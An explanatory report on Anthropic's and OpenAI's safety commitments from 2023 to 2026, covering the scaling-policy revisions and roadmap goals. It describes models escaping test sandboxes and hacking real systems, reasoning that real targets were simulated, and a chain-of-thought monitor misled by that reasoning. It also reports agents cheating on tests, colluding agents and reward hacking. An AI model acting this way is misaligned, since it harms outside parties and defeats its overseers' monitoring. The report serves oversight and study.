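In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models wrote in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and a reckless willingness to do harm to finish a task.

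The clearest evidence came from Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the technical output from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real. Researchers then replayed parts of the transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the systems were real, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

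Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no cooperation between models and no attempts to evade oversight. But it found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer would be private, and 13% of the time otherwise.

The audit before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, had described milder versions of both faults, but the company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the rate was about 30%.

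Anthropic probably made things worse by removing training exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with the exercises and another without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation and employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake and says it won't accept this sort of compromise for more powerful models.

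Other training tasks had faults too. In the largest group of biased-reasoning cases that Anthropic found in Mythos 5's training, the model broke a rule, reasoning that the tests would not check for it. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped to prevent this kind of behaviour by rewarding the process instead of the result.

The incident also exposed a weakness in chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated monitor reads a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning repeatedly described everything as simulated and the monitor also treated it that way. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

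In a separate case, testers at UK AISI had deliberately given models internet access, so a configuration error cannot explain what happened. They ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 was responsible in 9 of its 43 runs, which leaves one such run among the other 79. Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behave better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested.

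Anthropic commissioned METR to investigate the four break-ins independently, initially for eight weeks, and allowed its staff to share confidential information. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers had received the same access to internal systems as employees for safety reviews. Outside reviewers usually get much less access.

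### Is the 2027 target within reach?

Anthropic used its interpretability tools to help explain the break-ins. The results "weakly suggested" that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic said it trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers had more experience interpreting them, and was less sure of the interpretability results. Seventeen months after Amodei set the goal, the tools could add a little support to a diagnosis that rested mainly on other methods.

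Researchers elsewhere have lowered their expectations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains that his team stopped asking whether it was on track to break a model down completely into understandable parts and began asking what its tools were good for. Sparse autoencoders proved good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but much simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew what concept they were looking for.

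On an ordinary reading of Amodei's words, Anthropic will probably miss the target. The text-producing tool raised auditors' success at least fourfold in one difficult test, but it still finds a planted motive at most 15% of the time, and nobody has shown that it does better on motives that arise naturally. It has already helped Anthropic trace a fault that made a model answer English questions in other languages. If "most model problems" includes ordinary faults of that kind, the company may be able to report real progress by the end of 2027. Because Amodei set no test, Anthropic could still declare success on its own terms.

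## Anthropic's promise to pause and the dated goals that replaced it, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's research plans left it free to change course, but its Responsible Scaling Policy made a much firmer promise, to hold back any model the company could not make safe enough. Anthropic published the first version on September 19, 2023, before any other developer had issued such a policy. GovAI counts 11 companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic has revised its own eight times. In February 2026 it removed the promise, which had been central to the policy.

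### Thresholds, safeguards and a pause

The policy was a set of conditional commitments. A capability threshold described something a future model might be able to do, such as significantly helping a person with a basic technical education build and use a biological weapon. Anthropic attached safeguards to each threshold and grouped them into AI Safety Levels, with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. The safeguards protected against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anthropic would have to stop if a model was about to cross a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

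Anthropic first stated its promise to pause indirectly. In its 2023 announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, the company wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up with its scaling. It hoped this would give it an incentive to solve safety problems, since it could resume scaling only by solving them. The wording was more direct by 2025, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* began by calling the policy a public commitment.

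That version also required Anthropic to test a model thoroughly if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last model tested that way, or if six months of later improvements had accumulated. If the tests could not show that the model was unlikely to cross a threshold, Anthropic would act as though it had crossed one.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed some small breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one domain were not designed to leave the sixfold safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these breaches posed minimal risk. It then relaxed the rules, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

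Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as models improved. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive neatly in levels. Two months later, when the company moved to ASL-3, it still had not said what ASL-4 would involve.

### The safeguards of May 2025

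The policy's clearest success was the ASL-3 standard for misuse, which Anthropic put into effect in May 2025. By then its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that they would not help a novice build a weapon. It also had no good evidence that they would, but the policy required it to act even without proof of danger.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, automated filters that read customers' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) without a policy very much like this one. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy.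 Engineers had to build them into the products and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and the partners that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate.

This is an insider's judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He gives most of the credit to the public goal and little to the threat of a pause, and the system he later designed keeps the goals and removes most of the threat.

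The security half of ASL-3 is a weaker example. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended the policy so that its defences against theft no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, or any insiders working for a state. Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated insiders recruited by states. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological danger came mostly from large numbers of people using models without safeguards. Karnofsky recalls that some staff had thought the standard covered sophisticated employees, but he considers it unrealistic to have met such a standard in the time they had. Anthropic met a standard that it had narrowed the same month. The verdict is "kept" for the safeguards against misuse and "changed" for security.

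### What version 3.0 took out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the company's earlier commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to put in place whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious list it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

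| What a model can do | Safeguards in version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Help novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve on them |
| Help expert teams make far more dangerous ones | ASL-4, still undefined | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses; propose policies to governments |
| Do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable | None, because Anthropic removed the threshold |
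| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and a similar written case | Work on public goals; publish Risk Reports that an outside expert reviews |

ASL-4 security was supposed to protect a model's weights from theft by state-level attackers. That standard now appears only in the recommendations to industry, where it roughly matches Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

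On February 10 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Only two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. However, it had already begun writing sabotage risk reports for its strongest models without waiting for them to cross the threshold, and those reports cover much of what the written case would have covered.

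Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

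Neither promise applies if even one capable rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic wrote the new version largely because it expects that situation. GovAI explains that the old policy started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if rivals were careless. The new one, by GovAI's account, starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

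The company's main reason is that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on without them, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

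Anthropic also admitted that the thresholds had not worked as it had hoped. It had expected a model that crossed one to produce clear evidence of danger, which would persuade governments and other companies to act. In biology, its models have stayed in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where it cannot show whether the risk is low or high. Even a large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available. Meanwhile, governments moved slowly. The company believed it might be impossible to meet the highest standards alone, and cited RAND's statement that its top security level is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet it, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

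Karnofsky also argues that Anthropic's staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that its models were not capable enough to cross the next threshold. Declaring that one had crossed it would have obliged the company to pause development or slow it just as drastically because, in his view, there was no other way to protect the model's weights from state-backed thieves within about two years. He doesn't think staff made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself.

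The argument is persuasive, and it applies to any conditional commitment where the company decides whether the condition has been met. But it is at least as good a reason to let someone else decide as it is to remove the consequence. Version 3.0 took only a small step toward letting others decide. It required an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge the conclusions.

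GovAI accepts that the collective action problem is real, but points out that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation than it was.

### Did Anthropic break a commitment?

Many people thought so. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as writing that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A commenter under Karnofsky's post recalled that in almost every conversation Anthropic employees had contrasted the policy with vaguer assurances about not pushing capabilities forward. They had called it an explicit commitment and told the commenter to hold the company to it.

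Karnofsky replies that he never saw such policies as a way to make careful companies slow down alone. A voluntary pause was not a core goal when he worked on the idea with METR in 2023, and METR's original description suggested an escape clause to use if others rushed ahead. He concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

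The old texts partly support him. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, in October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Version 2.2 also let Anthropic use interim measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. One reviewer, commenting under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, had already called the company's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause.

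The texts also support the critics. Anthropic put the commitment in the opening sentence and the exception in a footnote. The exception had conditions, and in the second version the company promised that if it used the exception, it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Anthropic never claimed to be using the exception. In version 3.0 it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic rewrote the promise before it became burdensome, when the company expected that its models might soon cross thresholds that would make it so.

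Karnofsky answers that waiting until the last moment would have sent other companies a worse signal than a reasoned revision. GovAI first reacted negatively to the change but came to a similar view, and thinks it is better to be honest than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow. It had never thought a pause was likely, but it believes that without the promise Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

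The verdict on the promise to pause is "changed" because Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrower situations. "Dropped" would be just as accurate for the situation Anthropic considers likely, in which a careless rival is close behind.

### Later versions

Some readers took version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would pause only in the situations it listed. On April 2, in version 3.1, the company clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit. In the latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in situations it did not list, too. This is a hope in the sense used earlier, because no event could show that Anthropic had failed to consider a pause.

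The company also kept adjusting the definition of "highly capable", on which both promises to delay depend. Under version 3.4, the definition is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the speed, a year's gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

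It makes a large difference that Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the earlier pace, rather than with what the pace would have been without AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI systems doing research kept it at ninefold. By Anthropic's arithmetic, AI has doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold gain equals two years of threefold gains. The company would not count this, because the overall pace is no faster than before, and a steady trend gives less reason to expect an explosion. The definition suits its purpose of detecting runaway self-improvement, but it also means that AI could do a large part of Anthropic's research without triggering either promise, as long as it could not yet replace the whole research staff.

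Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who must receive the completely unredacted Risk Reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. But it had relied on employees who read the full reports to object if the public version hid too much.

### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a delay that its policy did not require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" but that developers needed to slow down. Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that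 build its models to safety and security work, beyond the dozens it had already moved.

The company had taken two other steps that are easy to confuse with this one. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests the law might require 60 to 90 days.

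The six-week delay supports Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic could still pause after giving up its promise to do so. The old policy would also have required holding back a release until the classifiers improved. But six weeks is short, and Karnofsky did not expect such a policy to make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. Amodei wrote that the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, but the press accounts mention no standard that the safeguards have to meet. Without one, outsiders will not be able to tell whether Anthropic resumed because the work was done or because a competitor was catching up. Investors did not treat the delay as a serious cost, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

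Earlier in November, according to Nolan, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3.0 replaced much of the old threat of a pause with dated public goals. Karnofsky compared the change to a runner in a five-kilometre race, who does better aiming for a personal record than for a world record. He thought embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews would be enough to make staff take the goals seriously, though he called this an open question. The first eight months provide some evidence on it. The table follows Anthropic's change log and archive, with the verdicts added.

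| Goal | First target date | Changes | Status on October 19, 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start security research projects | April 1, 2026 | None | Two projects under way by April 2 | Kept, give or take a day |
| Mock secure research environment, first phase | May 15, 2026 | On May 5, moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved", without physical security controls | Late |
| Prototype that ties a model's output to its weights | September 30, 2026 | New name | Prototype running | Kept |
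| Report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | None | Finished March 29; no new goal followed | Kept |
| Policy roadmap | July 1, 2026 | None | Declared met on July 8 | Kept, or late by a week at most |
| Automated red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | None | Completed October 6 | Kept, early |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Reworded July 10 | Retired, with no successor | Dropped |
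| General security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Two areas added October 19 | Open | None yet |
| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | None | Open | None yet |
| Monitoring of all critical AI development inside the company | January 1, 2027 | None | Open | None yet |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | December 15, 2026 | Added October 19 | Open | None yet |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI | January 15, 2027 | Added October 19 | Open | None yet |

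The mock research environment was a small simulation of how Anthropic would work under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside world. In May the company delayed the first phase to put people on general security improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much the restrictions would slow its staff, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical controls in the original description because it gave priority to other work. Flexible goals are meant to allow this kind of delay, and the new plan for isolated systems suggests that Anthropic learned something from the project.

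The other project addressed the risk of attackers secretly altering a model after training. Anthropic's prototype checks whether a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all text passed between its internal systems, which revealed one rare and harmless fault.

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework as the policy roadmap. The framework's date is not in its log, so Anthropic may have met the goal on time. The newest policy goal has the same weakness as the data-retention goal. Anthropic has until January 15 to publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one, and either would meet the goal.

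Of the goals in the table, red-teaming had the best result. Red-teaming means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic wanted an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It tested its automated system on eight questions from the bounty against three generations of classifiers, a total of 24 combinations. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while people took weeks or months.

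The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison used only the biological classifiers. Anthropic also compared the system with the single best human entry each time, not with everything the participants found together. Success at this goal is mixed news for safety, because it means an automated attacker can break the classifiers better than the best human. Less than two months later, Amodei said the classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. Neither Anthropic's log nor the press accounts connect his statement to this result.

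### The retired alignment goal

The roadmap had only one goal under the heading of alignment. In February, Anthropic aimed to ensure by October 1 that its training and its models' behaviour matched Claude's Constitution, its public description of the kind of entity it wants Claude to be and the principles it hopes Claude will follow. It had high confidence only in the parts of the alignment assessments that did not use interpretability, and moderate confidence in the rest.

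On July 10 Anthropic changed one condition, the deadline for updating the Constitution's public text. It had originally promised to do this within 90 days of relevant internal updates. Now the 90 days begin when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new text, internally or externally. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording can allow a longer delay. If the company revised the Constitution on January 1 and deployed a model trained on it on April 1, the public text would be due on April 1 under the old wording and June 30 under the new one.

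On October 19, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal and reported on its parts.

| Part of the goal | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | Done |
| Check models' behaviour against it in alignment assessments | Done, with results for every model it assessed |
| Use interpretability in the assessments | Done; the evidence appears in all recent system cards |
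| Test its alignment arguments thoroughly, probably on deliberately misaligned models | Done, though less extensively than it had intended |
| Review a representative sample of training data and rewards | Started, then stopped as a routine |

Parts of the February goal were more specific than the October account. Anthropic had aimed for interpretability to reveal something that behavioural tests alone would miss. In October it reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, but didn't say whether it had met that aim. It had also undertaken to audit, within a reasonable period, certain powerful models that it uses only internally. The October account doesn't separate those from public models, so the verdict on that part is "cannot be checked".

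Anthropic fell short on the testing that would show whether the assessments work. OpenAI's Superalignment team also planned this kind of stress test and never reported doing it in full. Anthropic wrote in February that its earlier exercises were too limited to count as thorough. In October it had still done less than it intended, but it published findings from this work in its Risk Reports.

Anthropic stopped the review of training data because it had found nothing that existing checks missed, and a later repeat on another sample also found nothing. That is a reasonable ground for stopping, but a review may also find nothing because its method is flawed. While investigating the break-ins, Anthropic had found faulty tasks in Claude Mythos 5's training, and it has not said whether the review covered them.

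The overall verdict is "dropped", even though Anthropic did much of the work, because it gave up the goal as a whole after the deadline had passed and did not replace it with another alignment goal. The only dated obligation left is the 90-day rule for the public text. Anthropic said it wanted more time to consider which goals are most effective for alignment, and promised to publish its thinking but gave no date. Its audits had just missed serious misalignment in Mythos 5, which may be a good reason to reconsider, but Anthropic did not cite it.

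Anthropic still needs the work that the goal described. In the same roadmap, it calls it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It still lists systematic alignment audits and other measures for upholding Claude's Constitution among the things it expects to have accomplished by then.

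## OpenAI's approach after Superalignment, 2025 to 2026

*How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from March 2025, is the closest OpenAI has come to replacing the Superalignment plan. It contains no deadline or figure for compute, and it doesn't mention the 2023 plan.

### Learning by releasing

OpenAI said it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. Under that earlier view, the only way to prepare was to practice by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, which OpenAI gave as its reason for initially holding back GPT-2. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, the first AGI among them. In that case, it reasoned, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and releasing a model "aids rather than opposes safety".

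Under what it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI tests a model, releases it, watches what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next one. If the risks look too high for a general release, it may limit the model to trusted users or release only tools that the model has developed.

In a case from July 2026, OpenAI let its staff use a new model that could work alone for long periods, then withdrew access after several incidents. It turned the failures into tests and found that improving a model's results on them also made the model safer in real use.

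The method works better against failures that people notice and can undo than against a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to. OpenAI partly conceded this, writing that lessons from earlier models are useful but "not definitive" for later ones.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history, according to Fortune (2025). He thought the new statement tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the statement strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them.

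The second main principle is defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that a failure gets through only if all of them miss it. OpenAI trains models to hold certain values, follow instructions and resist hostile inputs, and adds monitoring and ordinary security. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three safeguards misses 10% of failures. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If a shared weakness makes them all miss the same failures, 10% still get through.

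OpenAI also wanted methods that improve as models become more capable. Its examples were AI-written critiques, which came out of the Superalignment work, and using its reasoning model o1 to improve o1's own alignment. It was exploring ways to use compute directly for alignment, for instance by keeping the reward model strong relative to the model it trains. OpenAI still believed that greater intelligence could help align superintelligence, but said this was "not yet proven".

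### The 2027 goal and the compute pledge

| Part of a plan | July 2023 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | Make each new system safe, with methods that improve as models do |
| Deadline | July 2027 | None |
| Resources | A fifth of the compute secured by July 2023 | No figure |
| Test of success | Convince the machine learning and safety community | None for the whole problem; tests of each model before and after release |
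| Condition for stopping | None | None stated; a separate policy, the Preparedness Framework, guides hard choices |

OpenAI's main safety posts of August and September 2026 don't mention the July 2027 goal either. The company has stopped talking about the goal without announcing that it was giving it up.

OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it wrote that such a system could also work on alignment. The new date is almost two years later than Leike had hoped for and eight months after the old deadline for solving alignment, for which OpenAI has set no new date. It admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to recursive self-improvement with aligned systems.

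The verdict on the 2027 goal is "dropped", because OpenAI replaced its promise to solve the alignment problem with a date for building one of the tools. "Changed" could also be argued, since the company still plans to automate alignment research.

These statements contain no new pledge of compute for safety. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was devoting more compute to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but the company did not say what share of its compute.

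That month, OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model, whether for customers, in tests or during training. If 30 of every 100 units of the company's compute went to inference that it monitors, the monitoring would use about 6 units. Unlike the old pledge, this figure is an estimate of ongoing compute use, which OpenAI could reduce by finding a more efficient monitor, and the compute goes to watching models rather than to research on how to align them.

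### Reading what a model writes to itself

OpenAI's main technical bet is chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated reading of a model's written reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, explained the choice in his essay *An Alien Mind* (September 6, 2026).

Pachocki thinks the hard part of alignment is generalisation, meaning that a model has to keep to human values in situations unlike its training, whether or not it believes anyone is watching. He described two ways to train for this. A company can reward good behaviour directly, but the model may learn only the cases that the training covered. It can also build on the decent behaviour already present in pretraining data, but hard training afterwards may teach the model to make its good-sounding thoughts fit whatever goal it has. He thought a non-OpenAI model had probably done this in recent security incidents,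 behaviour that sounds like the biased reasoning Anthropic found in Claude Mythos 5.

Nobody has a satisfactory theory that predicts how a model will generalise, so Pachocki thinks the ability to check alignment is arguably more important, for now, than the training methods.

The case for trusting a model's written reasoning depends on not rewarding or punishing that reasoning in training. Suppose a model cannot fix a bug and writes that it will make the tests pass some other way. If the trainers reward only the test result, training gives the model no direct reason to hide this plan. If they also punish the model for writing it, the model can avoid the punishment by learning either to fix the bug or to cheat without saying so, and the trainers would see no mention of cheating in either case.

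In early 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read the reasoning of another, o3-mini, and look for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. They reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and answers. Monitoring also worked when the reader was GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini. This partly answers the Superalignment question of how a weak supervisor can oversee a strong system, provided the strong system keeps writing down what it is doing.

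*Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (2025), by OpenAI's Tomek Korbak and others, gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning usually reveals how it reached its answer. Current models are built so that they have to write out their reasoning to solve difficult problems, and they struggle to leave information out even when told to. The paper also lists four things that could end this: reasoning that drifts away from readable English, training pressure on the reasoning, indirect pressure from other parts of training, and designs that let models reason without words.

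Researchers at several rival companies agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was worth protecting. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include Pachocki and staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, described it as promising but imperfect, because some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed.

OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users. Pachocki says this was mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look presentable, but also to stop competitors from training on it. The company has not always followed its own rule against such pressure. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post in an online community, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released GPT-5 models, and said it had found no clear evidence of harm. The post is a weak source, but outsiders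 would struggle to detect such a lapse unless the company reported it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI found that several models had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet while it was testing their hacking skills. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company reported that the models broke into parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

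A model that OpenAI had built only for internal research did most of it. Its agents were trying to cheat on their tests by finding the answers. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, but the agents rarely gave up. Agents meant to work separately found ways to communicate, and some took on goals that others passed to them. A few refused to take part.

An internal team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what it meant, and OpenAI resumed the tests.

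Iterative deployment helped little, because the harm came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Defence in depth failed because the company had not applied several of its layers, including its chain-of-thought monitors, to internal tests. When it later ran similar tests with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

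OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the claim probably overstates what the July system would have done.

### The pause and the limits on Astra

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company gathered evidence from smaller runs that its models were aligned. OpenAI gave neither a date nor a measurable standard for restarting the large run. It kept its promise to publish a technical report on the break-in within weeks, releasing it on August 26.

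OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the break-in and the hacking ability of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman mentioned a third, telling the journalist Alex Heath, whom thezvi quotes, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It then required Astra to run in its most secure research environments and began monitoring every use in which the model had tools. Many training runs and tests stopped until engineers could move them, starting with safety and alignment work.

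OpenAI also introduced a rule for the most serious alerts. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Few conditional commitments in the field are this precise, but outsiders do not see the alerts and cannot check whether staff follow the rule.

Anthropic responded that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its models, and in November it delayed its next model. Axios also noted that neither company was stopping.

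### Where the compute went

OpenAI published figures on the effects of the August restrictions. In the week after August 7, the allocation of computing chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. According to OpenAI, that rise offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages determine how compute was split before and after the restriction. If Astra had A units before the restriction and the other models had B, the others' extra compute, 0.172B, equals 0.85 × 0.592A, so B is about 2.9 times A. For a starting total of 100 units, Astra's allocation fell from about 25.5 to 10.4, the others' rose from 74.5 to 87.3, and the total fell to 97.7, a drop of just over 2%.

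The figures cover only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. The company had already cut that work sharply after July 20, so the starting point was low. Most of Astra's compute between July 20 and August 6 had been used to test the new safety and security measures, which means the restriction did not mainly displace ordinary capability research.

OpenAI concluded that compute is flexible and that debates about slowing AI should consider where restricted compute goes. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* was more critical, noting that this was all that a safety restriction achieved "inside one company that wanted it to work".

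The restriction was meant to confine a dangerous model to secure systems, and nothing in the figures suggests that it failed to do so. It did very little to slow AI development, because researchers used the chips for something else within a week. A real slowdown would have required OpenAI to limit total compute or reserve the freed chips for safety research, and it did neither.

### How readable is Astra's reasoning?

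OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Three days later, Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing" and gave three causes.

1. Models now mix reasoning with talking to people, other AI systems and tools. The company has to supervise many of those exchanges, so the boundary between what it trains and what it leaves alone has blurred.
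2. Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
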